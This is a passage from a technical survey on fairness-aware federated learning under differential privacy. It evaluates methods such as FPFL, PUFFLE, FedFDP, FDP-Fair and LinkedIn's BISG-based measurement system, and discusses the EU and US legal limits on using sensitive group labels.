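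The noise protects everything a user sends. A phone with one owner still has zeros in the other group's slots, but neither the server nor anyone who sees the model can reliably tell which slots held the zeros. However, clipping distorts the group statistics, because a phone whose vector is twice the permitted length counts only half as much in its group's error rate. The vector is probably long if the model works badly for the phone's owner, so the measured gap may be too small.

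Phones take only one gradient step per round because FPFL cannot use FedAvg's local training. If all of a phone's records belong to one group, that group's performance on the phone is the same as the overall performance on the phone, so the penalty would have no effect on its local steps.

### FPFL on Adult

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divided the Adult records among about 16,280 simulated users, with an average of two records each. They measured the share of high earners that the model wrongly classified as low earners. The gap is the largest difference between a group's rate and the rate for the whole test set, so the difference between the two groups is somewhat larger. All tests with noise used ε = 2.

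| Protection and users per round | Ordinary training, accuracy (%) | Ordinary training, gap (points) | FPFL, accuracy (%) | FPFL, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 200 users | 85.1 | 12.1 | 85.5 | 3.6 |
| Clipping, 200 users | 84.4 | 16.9 | 85.3 | 1.8 |
| Clipping and noise, 200 users | 82.8 | 17.1 | 79.3 | 6.0 |
| Clipping and noise, 1,000 users | 84.7 | 14.8 | 85.1 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 users per round, FPFL reduced the gap from 14.8 points to 0.1 without losing accuracy. It did much worse with 200 users per round because the noise was larger relative to the sums. The difference between gaps of 0.1 and 1.8 points means little because the penalty stops acting below two points and the tables don't report variation between runs. With a deeper network and 1,000 users per round, FPFL left a gap of 2.7 points with damping and 16.7 without it. Damping mattered much less for the smaller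 network, where the undamped version left a gap of 2.3 points.

The stated ε does not account for standardising the numerical features, which used means and variances from the training records. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that learning these statistics privately would increase ε slightly.

### Why FPFL collapsed on handwritten digits

The second test used digits written by 3,383 people, from the FEMNIST collection. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues altered the images to create three groups, so that 45% of the people appear to write in black pen, 45% in blue pen and 10% in white chalk on a blackboard. The researchers also blurred the chalk images and rotated them by 90 degrees. For this test, the gap is the largest difference between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, with a tolerance of four points.

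| Population assumed for the noise | Users per round | Ordinary private training, accuracy (%) | Ordinary private training, gap (points) | FPFL, accuracy (%) | FPFL, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,383 | 100 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| 338,300 | 2,000 | 95.1 | 15.7 | 90.3 | 7.4 |
| 3,383,000 | 2,000 | 95.1 | 15.3 | 92.7 | 7.3 |

At the real population size, FPFL with noise was no more accurate than guessing one of ten digits, and its gap was small only because it performed poorly for every group. Without noise, it reached 95.0% accuracy with a gap of 4.7 points, so the penalty itself did not cause the low accuracy.

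By a rough calculation, even with σ = 1 the noise would give the chalk group's measured accuracy an error of roughly 40 points, far more than the gap of 13 points in training without clipping or noise. A round with 100 people includes about ten chalk writers with some 1,080 images in total. The clipping bound is 350, so the noise on the number of chalk images and on the number of correct predictions would each have a standard deviation of 350. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that the sign of the penalty's gradient often flipped, which makes the penalty push the model to widen the gap. Because the extra statistics made the vector longer, the researchers also raised the clipping bound from 250 to 350, which increases the noise on the ordinary gradient as well.

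The larger populations are hypothetical, since the experiment kept the same 3,383 people and set the noise as if there were 100 or 1,000 times as many. In the first row of the table, each person takes part in about 59 of the 2,000 rounds. With a population of 338,300, each would take part in about 12, even though the number of users per round rose from 100 to 2,000, so each round needs less noise for the same ε. At σ = 1, the increase in users per round would by itself cut the error in the chalk group's accuracy from about 40 points to 2. The improvement is therefore due to both the larger population and the larger number of users per round.

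The remaining trade-off is unfavourable. If the chalk group is still furthest from the average, its accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.9% at the population of 338,300, while accuracy for the pen groups fell from about 97% to 91%. Out of 1,000 digits, the model would classify about four more chalk digits correctly and 52 fewer pen digits. At the largest population, the chalk group gained more and the pen groups lost less, but the gap was still above the tolerance.

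### PUFFLE and FedFDP: noise added by each client

Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, avoid the single step per round by letting each client calculate its own penalty. The client trains on

(1 − λ) × (gradient of the loss) + λ × (gradient of the statistical parity gap),

and clips each record's gradient and adds noise before using it. The user chooses a target gap, and each client raises λ when its own gap is above the target and lowers it when the gap is below. If a client has records from only one group, it uses noisy totals from the server in place of the missing figures. The total ε is the sum of three parts, for the training, the adjustment of λ and the counts that clients send to the server.

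On CelebA, the model without noise or a penalty had a gap of about 17 points between women and men. The table shows how much lower accuracy was at ε = 5 than with that model.

| Target gap (points) | Loss of accuracy, fixed λ | Loss of accuracy, adjustable λ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 8% |
| 9 | 13% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% |

Noise accounted for only about two percentage points of each accuracy loss, so most of the loss came from the penalty. The adjustable λ reduced accuracy more at two of the three targets. *FedPF* (2025) describes this kind of trade-off as a zero-sum game between accuracy on one side and privacy and fairness on the other.

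PUFFLE's published algorithm does not fully support its privacy guarantee. Each client sets its first λ in a round from its exact gap and sends the server a set of performance metrics without noise. The gap depends on how many records of each group are in the batch, so changing one person's group changes the gradients of other people's records. Clipping each record separately does not limit this effect. The experiments also use a δ of 0.0008, roughly one divided by the number of records on the smallest client. A procedure that published each record with that probability would satisfy the guarantee but expose about one record from a client of that size.

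FedFDP, by Ling and colleagues, takes the variance penalty on clients' losses, which needs no group labels, and applies it to individual records. The client multiplies each record's gradient by a factor that depends on how far the record's loss is from the average over all clients. It then clips the gradient, so a record whose gradient was already over the clipping limit gets no extra weight.

Clients also add noise to the losses they report. To limit the noise needed, each client caps its records' losses at its noisy average loss from the previous round. But this makes the reported losses shrink whether or not the model improves. Suppose half of a client's records have a loss of 0.2 and half have a loss of 1.8, and the model doesn't change. Ignoring the noise, the client reports 1.0 in the first round. In the next round it caps the high losses at 1.0 and reports 0.6, followed by 0.4 and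 0.3 in later rounds. A hospital could therefore report low losses even if the model serves a minority of its patients badly.

On MNIST at ε = 3.52, FedFDP was 95.1% accurate, compared with 93.4% for FedAvg with noise. Among the methods with noise, it also had the lowest variance of losses across clients, but that variance was 23 billion, compared with 0.004 for FedFDP without noise. Some clients must have had losses in the hundreds of thousands. The variance for FedAvg with noise was about five times larger. When losses are this large, a lower variance is poor evidence of fairness.

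### A two-step classifier with a guaranteed gap

None of these methods guarantees how large the gap will be for new people. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) proves such a guarantee for FDP-Fair, which sets different decision cut-offs for two groups and uses no penalty during training.

Each site divides its records in half. From the first half, it estimates each group's share of the records and the probability of a positive outcome for people with given features, and adds noise to both. The server combines the estimates. From the second half, each site counts how many people in each group have scores in each of many small intervals, again with noise. The server uses these counts to find the smallest shift τ in the cut-offs that brings the statistical parity gap close to the chosen limit α. The cut-offs are

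1/2 + τ / (2π₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − τ / (2π₀) for group 0,

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares. If group 1 makes up 10% of the population and τ is −0.02, its cut-off drops from 0.50 to 0.40 and the majority's rises to 0.511. The smaller group's cut-off moves more because changing decisions for a small group affects fewer people.

To find τ, the server needs the number of people above many possible cut-offs. Adding up hundreds of noisy interval counts would also add up their noise. The sites therefore also count people in larger intervals, forming a tree in which each larger interval combines two from the level below. The server can then add up a few large intervals instead of many small ones. Each person falls into one interval per level, and with 1,024 small intervals there are only ten levels.

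For a single site, Xue and Yu prove that, if neither group's share falls below a fixed minimum, then with high probability the gap exceeds α by at most an amount of order 1/√N + 1/(Nε), where N is the number of records. At N = 10,000 and ε = 1, these terms are 0.01 and 0.0001, so sampling error seems to matter much more than the noise added for privacy. However, the noise grows as the smaller group shrinks. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on the gap has a standard deviation of about 1 point if the second half of the data contains 1,000 people from that group, and about 10 points if it contains 100. With several sites, the permitted excess is larger because it also includes errors in the estimated probabilities.

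FDP-Fair requires a person's group to make a decision about them. The noise protects people whose records were used to set the cut-offs, but anyone who later applies for a loan would have to tell the lender their group.

### GAP-FL: separate output layers for each group

GAP-FL, a research prototype, tries to stop noise from harming some groups more than others by dividing the model. All clients train a shared part with DP-SGD. Each client also trains a separate output layer for each demographic group without noise, and never sends these layers to the server. The noise therefore isn't added to a small group's output layer, though it still affects the shared part. Someone who can query a hospital's finished model could still learn something from the unprotected layers. The client also has to know each person's group to choose the right layer, and a layer trained on only a few patients may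 memorise their data.

### Whose data the noise protects

| Method | Who adds the noise | What it protects | Does it hide the group label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Each phone | Only the group label | Yes, unless the phone also sends something that reveals it |
| Juarez and Korolova's method | Each phone | The owner's group and performance value | Yes |
| FPFL | A secure protocol, on the sum | Everything one user sends | Yes |
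| PUFFLE | Each client | One record | In the noisy counts, but not in the messages without noise |
| FedFDP | Each client | One record | It uses no group label |
| FDP-Fair | Each site | One record | Yes, as part of the record |
| GAP-FL | Each client, on the shared part | One record | Only in the shared part of the model |

As with PrivFairFL, protecting individual records is not enough to hide a phone owner's group if the owner has many records. This problem did not arise in PUFFLE's tests because clients held records from many people. In a hospital, the record-level guarantee works well if each patient has one record. For a patient with ten visits on file, the privacy loss could be up to ten times the stated ε, unless the hospital first merges those visits or limits how many it uses.

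## Training when group labels are missing or may not be collected

Most of the penalties and limits described so far require each person's group to be available somewhere, if only on their own phone. LinkedIn asks its American members for their race and ethnicity in a voluntary survey, but only about 6% have answered. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) explains that such data can be missing because members may not want to disclose it and because privacy rules encourage companies to hold as little sensitive data as possible. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that a gap measured among the 6% may not hold for other members, because the 6% chose to answer.

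Many companies have never asked their users which groups they belong to. Hospitals hold more personal information, but Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, consider it unrealistic to expect accurate records of every patient's race, religion or sexual orientation. Adding labels later is expensive, and the groups that need protection may change after the model is in use.

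### What the law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation or a few other characteristics, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law. Sex and age are not among these characteristics, so comparing women and men does not require an exception, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

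The EU's AI Act created an exception for bias. Under its Article 10(5), providers of high-risk AI systems could process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from getting a service. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The permission now stands in a new article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists the conditions:

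- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
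- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The extension creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems already have that duty under another part of the Act.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids US lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But for mortgages on a borrower's main home, it requires lenders to request some of this information so that regulators can monitor lending. A group of banks could therefore measure a racial gap in a mortgage model but usually not in a car-loan model. Using the mortgage labels in training might still be illegal, because the Act forbids treating applicants differently by race.

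These rules still apply when the label stays on the device. The GDPR counts any use of personal data as processing, and the company that designs the training determines what the phone does with the label. Regulation B restricts asking for the label, so a lender's app that asked for a borrower's race would probably break the rule even if the answer stayed on the phone.

Keeping labels on the device makes the EU conditions easier to meet. If a noisy total is enough to compute a penalty, a company will find it hard to argue that collecting each person's label is strictly necessary. Among hospitals, the ban on access by other parties matters more, because the server's operator is usually a separate organisation. A total over hundreds of patients is probably not personal data, but a count of one or two patients may be. Article 4a leaves open whether sending a masked or encrypted contribution counts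 as giving another party access.

### Equal performance across clients

A server without group labels can still try to make the model work equally well for every client, which may help badly served groups but can also miss gaps between groups. Suppose two hospitals each have 80 majority patients, for whom the model is 95% accurate, and 20 minority patients, for whom it is 70% accurate. The model is 90% accurate at both hospitals despite the 25-point gap between groups. Papadaki and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that fairness across clients guarantees fairness across groups only in special cases, such as when each client has records from a single group.

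Rychener and colleagues tested agnostic federated learning on the Communities and Crime data, with each US state as a client. It protected the worst-served state but did not achieve group fairness. A state can contain both communities with a high share of Black residents and communities with a low share, so better predictions for the worst-served state do not necessarily narrow the gap between the two groups.

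The choice of measure may also have contributed. Rychener and colleagues measured the statistical parity gap. Even a perfect predictor has such a gap if one group of communities has above-average violent crime more often than the other. The result therefore does not show whether agnostic federated learning made the groups' error rates more equal.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that when sensitive attributes are unavailable, fairness could mean equal access to effective models, for example through personalisation. This is a reasonable aim for phones, but checking whether a particular minority has received an effective model still requires some information about who belongs to it.

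### Protecting the worst-served records

Papadaki and colleagues protect groups without specifying them in advance. The designer chooses only ρ, the smallest share of the records that a protected group may have, and training lowers the average loss over the fraction ρ of records with the highest losses. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and there are ten records, two with losses of 0.9 and 0.7 and the other eight with losses of 0.1. The worst fifth is the first two records, whose average loss is 0.8. No group that makes up at least a fifth of the records can have a higher average loss, whether it is defined by race, age or any other attribute.

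The training objective is

(1 − w) · [c + (1/ρ) · average of max(0, ℓ − c)] + w · (average of ℓ),

where ℓ is a record's loss, c is a threshold and w is a number between 0 and 1. With the best choice of c, the part in square brackets equals the average loss of the worst-served records. In the example, c = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.8. With w = 0.1, a record above the threshold counts 4.6 times as much as in FedAvg, and a record below it counts a tenth as much. Keeping w above zero prevents training from ignoring well-served records, which would allow levelling down.

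A round has these steps:

1. The server sends the clients the model and the threshold c.
2. Each client adjusts both by gradient descent. It raises c if more than a share ρ of its records have losses above c, and lowers c if fewer do.
3. The clients return both, and the server averages them.

Because all clients start each round from the same threshold, the worst-served fifth of records across all hospitals can include 30% of the records at one hospital and 10% at another of the same size. Selecting the worst-served fifth at each hospital separately would underestimate how many records are poorly served at the first.

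The message is only one number longer than in FedAvg and contains no group label, but the extra number can reveal something about the client. If a client takes one step, the change in c shows roughly what share of its records have losses above the threshold. On a phone, a high share means the model works badly for the owner, which is a clue to the owner's group if the server knows which groups the model serves badly. Secure aggregation would hide each client's number, since the server needs only averages.

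Papadaki and colleagues tested the method on mortality data from 11 hospitals, employment records, handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. With w close to zero, the method did about as well for the worst-served records as two methods that train on pooled data. FedAvg and agnostic federated learning did worse for those records but had lower average losses when ρ was small. With small ρ, the method did worse for those records when clients took five or ten local steps per round instead of one, so it loses some of the communication savings that FedAvg gets from taking more local steps.

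In this comparison, however, the "worst group" is the set of test records with the highest losses, so the results do not show how much any racial group or either sex gained.

Small minorities are also hard to protect with this method. Suppose 90% of people have a positive outcome and the model has no information to tell them apart. With the usual logarithmic loss and w close to zero, the best prediction at ρ = 0.5 is an 80% chance of a positive outcome. For any ρ up to 0.2, it is 50%, because a more confident prediction would make the loss too high for the 10% with a negative outcome. Papadaki and colleagues likewise find that below some critical ρ, the best model gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the person's features. Protecting a minority that makes up 5% of the records requires a ρ of at most 0.05, which may be below that point. With group labels, training could protect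 this minority without also protecting every other possible 5% of the records.

### Inferring the group from names and addresses

If a penalty needs a particular group, the remaining option is to guess who belongs to it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race and ethnicity from US census tables:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) · P(area | group).

For example, suppose there are only two groups, and 70% of the people with a certain surname are White and 30% are Black. Someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.01% of the country's White population and 0.05% of its Black population. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.00007 for White and 0.00015 for Black, so the probability that the person is Black is 68%. The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which Osoba and colleagues acknowledge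 is probably untrue.

Errors in inferred group labels distort the measured gap. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for 200 minority members and 90% accurate for 800 majority members. The inference method labels 150 of the minority members correctly but labels 80 majority members as minority. The table compares the true gap with two possible results.

| Labels | Minority, accuracy (%) | Majority, accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
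|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 70.0 | 90.0 | 20.0 |
| Inferred, with errors unrelated to accuracy | 77.0 | 88.7 | 11.7 |
| Inferred, with errors related to district | 63.5 | 92.7 | 29.2 |

In the second row, each inferred group mixes members of both real groups, so the measured gap shrinks. In the last row, the model works badly in certain districts, and the inference labels everyone there as minority. Accuracy in those districts is 60% for the 150 minority members and 70% for the 80 majority members. The other 50 minority members live elsewhere and are labelled as majority, and the model is always right for them. The measured gap is too large because it partly reflects differences between districts.

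Using probabilities instead of fixed labels can still shrink the measured gap. Suppose half the population has an 80% chance of being in the minority and the other half a 20% chance, and these probabilities are correct. The model's accuracy is again 70% for the minority and 90% for the majority. Weighting each person's result by the probabilities gives 76.4% and 83.6%, a gap of 7.2 points instead of 20. Osoba and colleagues write that their weighted averages handle vague probabilities correctly, but they also list this shrinkage as a limitation.

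Inference can invade privacy even when the guess is wrong. It records the probable race of someone who may have chosen not to disclose it, and others could later use that record for another purpose, including discrimination. An inferred label may also fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin.

### LinkedIn's measurement system

LinkedIn uses BISG to check its ranking systems for racial and ethnic gaps. Osoba and colleagues designed the process so that no team sees a member's identity, probable race and model results together:

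1. A fairness team calculates six probabilities for each member, one per racial or ethnic category. It combines them with the survey answers, after randomising the answers with ε = 4.5, which changes about 5% of them. It also slightly alters very confident estimates, so that they do not stand out from survey answers.
2. The team encrypts the members' identifiers and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
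3. The product team encrypts the identifiers again, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own encrypted identifiers and model results.
4. The fairness team adds its own encryption to the product team's identifiers. The order of encryption does not matter, so identifiers of the same member now match. The team joins the tables and deletes the identifiers.
5. It decrypts the probabilities and uses them to calculate weighted totals of the results, which remain encrypted. The product team decrypts only what it needs to obtain each group's average.

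The randomisation alone gives weak protection, because at ε = 4.5 an answer can be up to 90 times as likely under one true category as under another. The system relies mainly on encryption and deletion. LinkedIn also requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each measurement, partly to stop anyone from isolating individuals by comparing results.

Both teams work for LinkedIn, which still has the names and locations needed to repeat the inference. The claim that neither team can link a joined row to a member is also too strong. A surname and area can produce a distinctive set of six probabilities, and the system leaves most of these unchanged. The fairness team could recalculate them and sometimes identify a member who was in the test, though it still could not read that member's results.

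Osoba and colleagues report no statistically significant gaps in two systems. In the system that ranks members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else. In the system that recommends items, they compared recommendation quality across all six categories. Quality in every category was below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because the test excluded members outside the United States and in some states.

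These results are weak evidence that no gaps exist. Vague probabilities shrink the measured gaps, and the confidence intervals ignore errors in the inferred probabilities. LinkedIn also reports a gap only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which can miss statistically significant differences. For example, independent estimates of 80% and 83%, each with a margin of 2 points, have overlapping intervals but differ significantly at the 5% level. A check on artificial data recovered known values to within 0.0003, which supports the accuracy of the encrypted arithmetic but not of the inferred labels.

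### From measuring a gap to training against it

LinkedIn's system measures gaps between groups in finished models but does not use them in training. Measuring the gaps requires only a few averages per group, whereas training with a penalty typically requires a gradient, with one number for every model parameter, in each round. Encrypting and adding up millions of numbers for each group would take far more computation.

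In federated learning, each phone could store the census tables, estimate its owner's probability of belonging to each group, and divide its loss between the group slots in proportion before masking the values. A phone with a loss of 0.50 and probabilities of 68% and 32% would report losses of 0.34 and 0.16 and counts of 0.68 and 0.32. The server could recover only the totals, but the errors in the labels would remain.

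In the example where a true gap of 20 points appears as 11.7, a limit of 5 points on the measured gap would allow a true gap of about 8.5. In the example with districts, the penalty would give extra weight to majority members in badly served districts and too little to minority members elsewhere. Accurate labels for a representative sample could help correct these errors. LinkedIn's survey answers are not a representative sample, and Osoba and colleagues leave adapting BISG to LinkedIn's members for future work.
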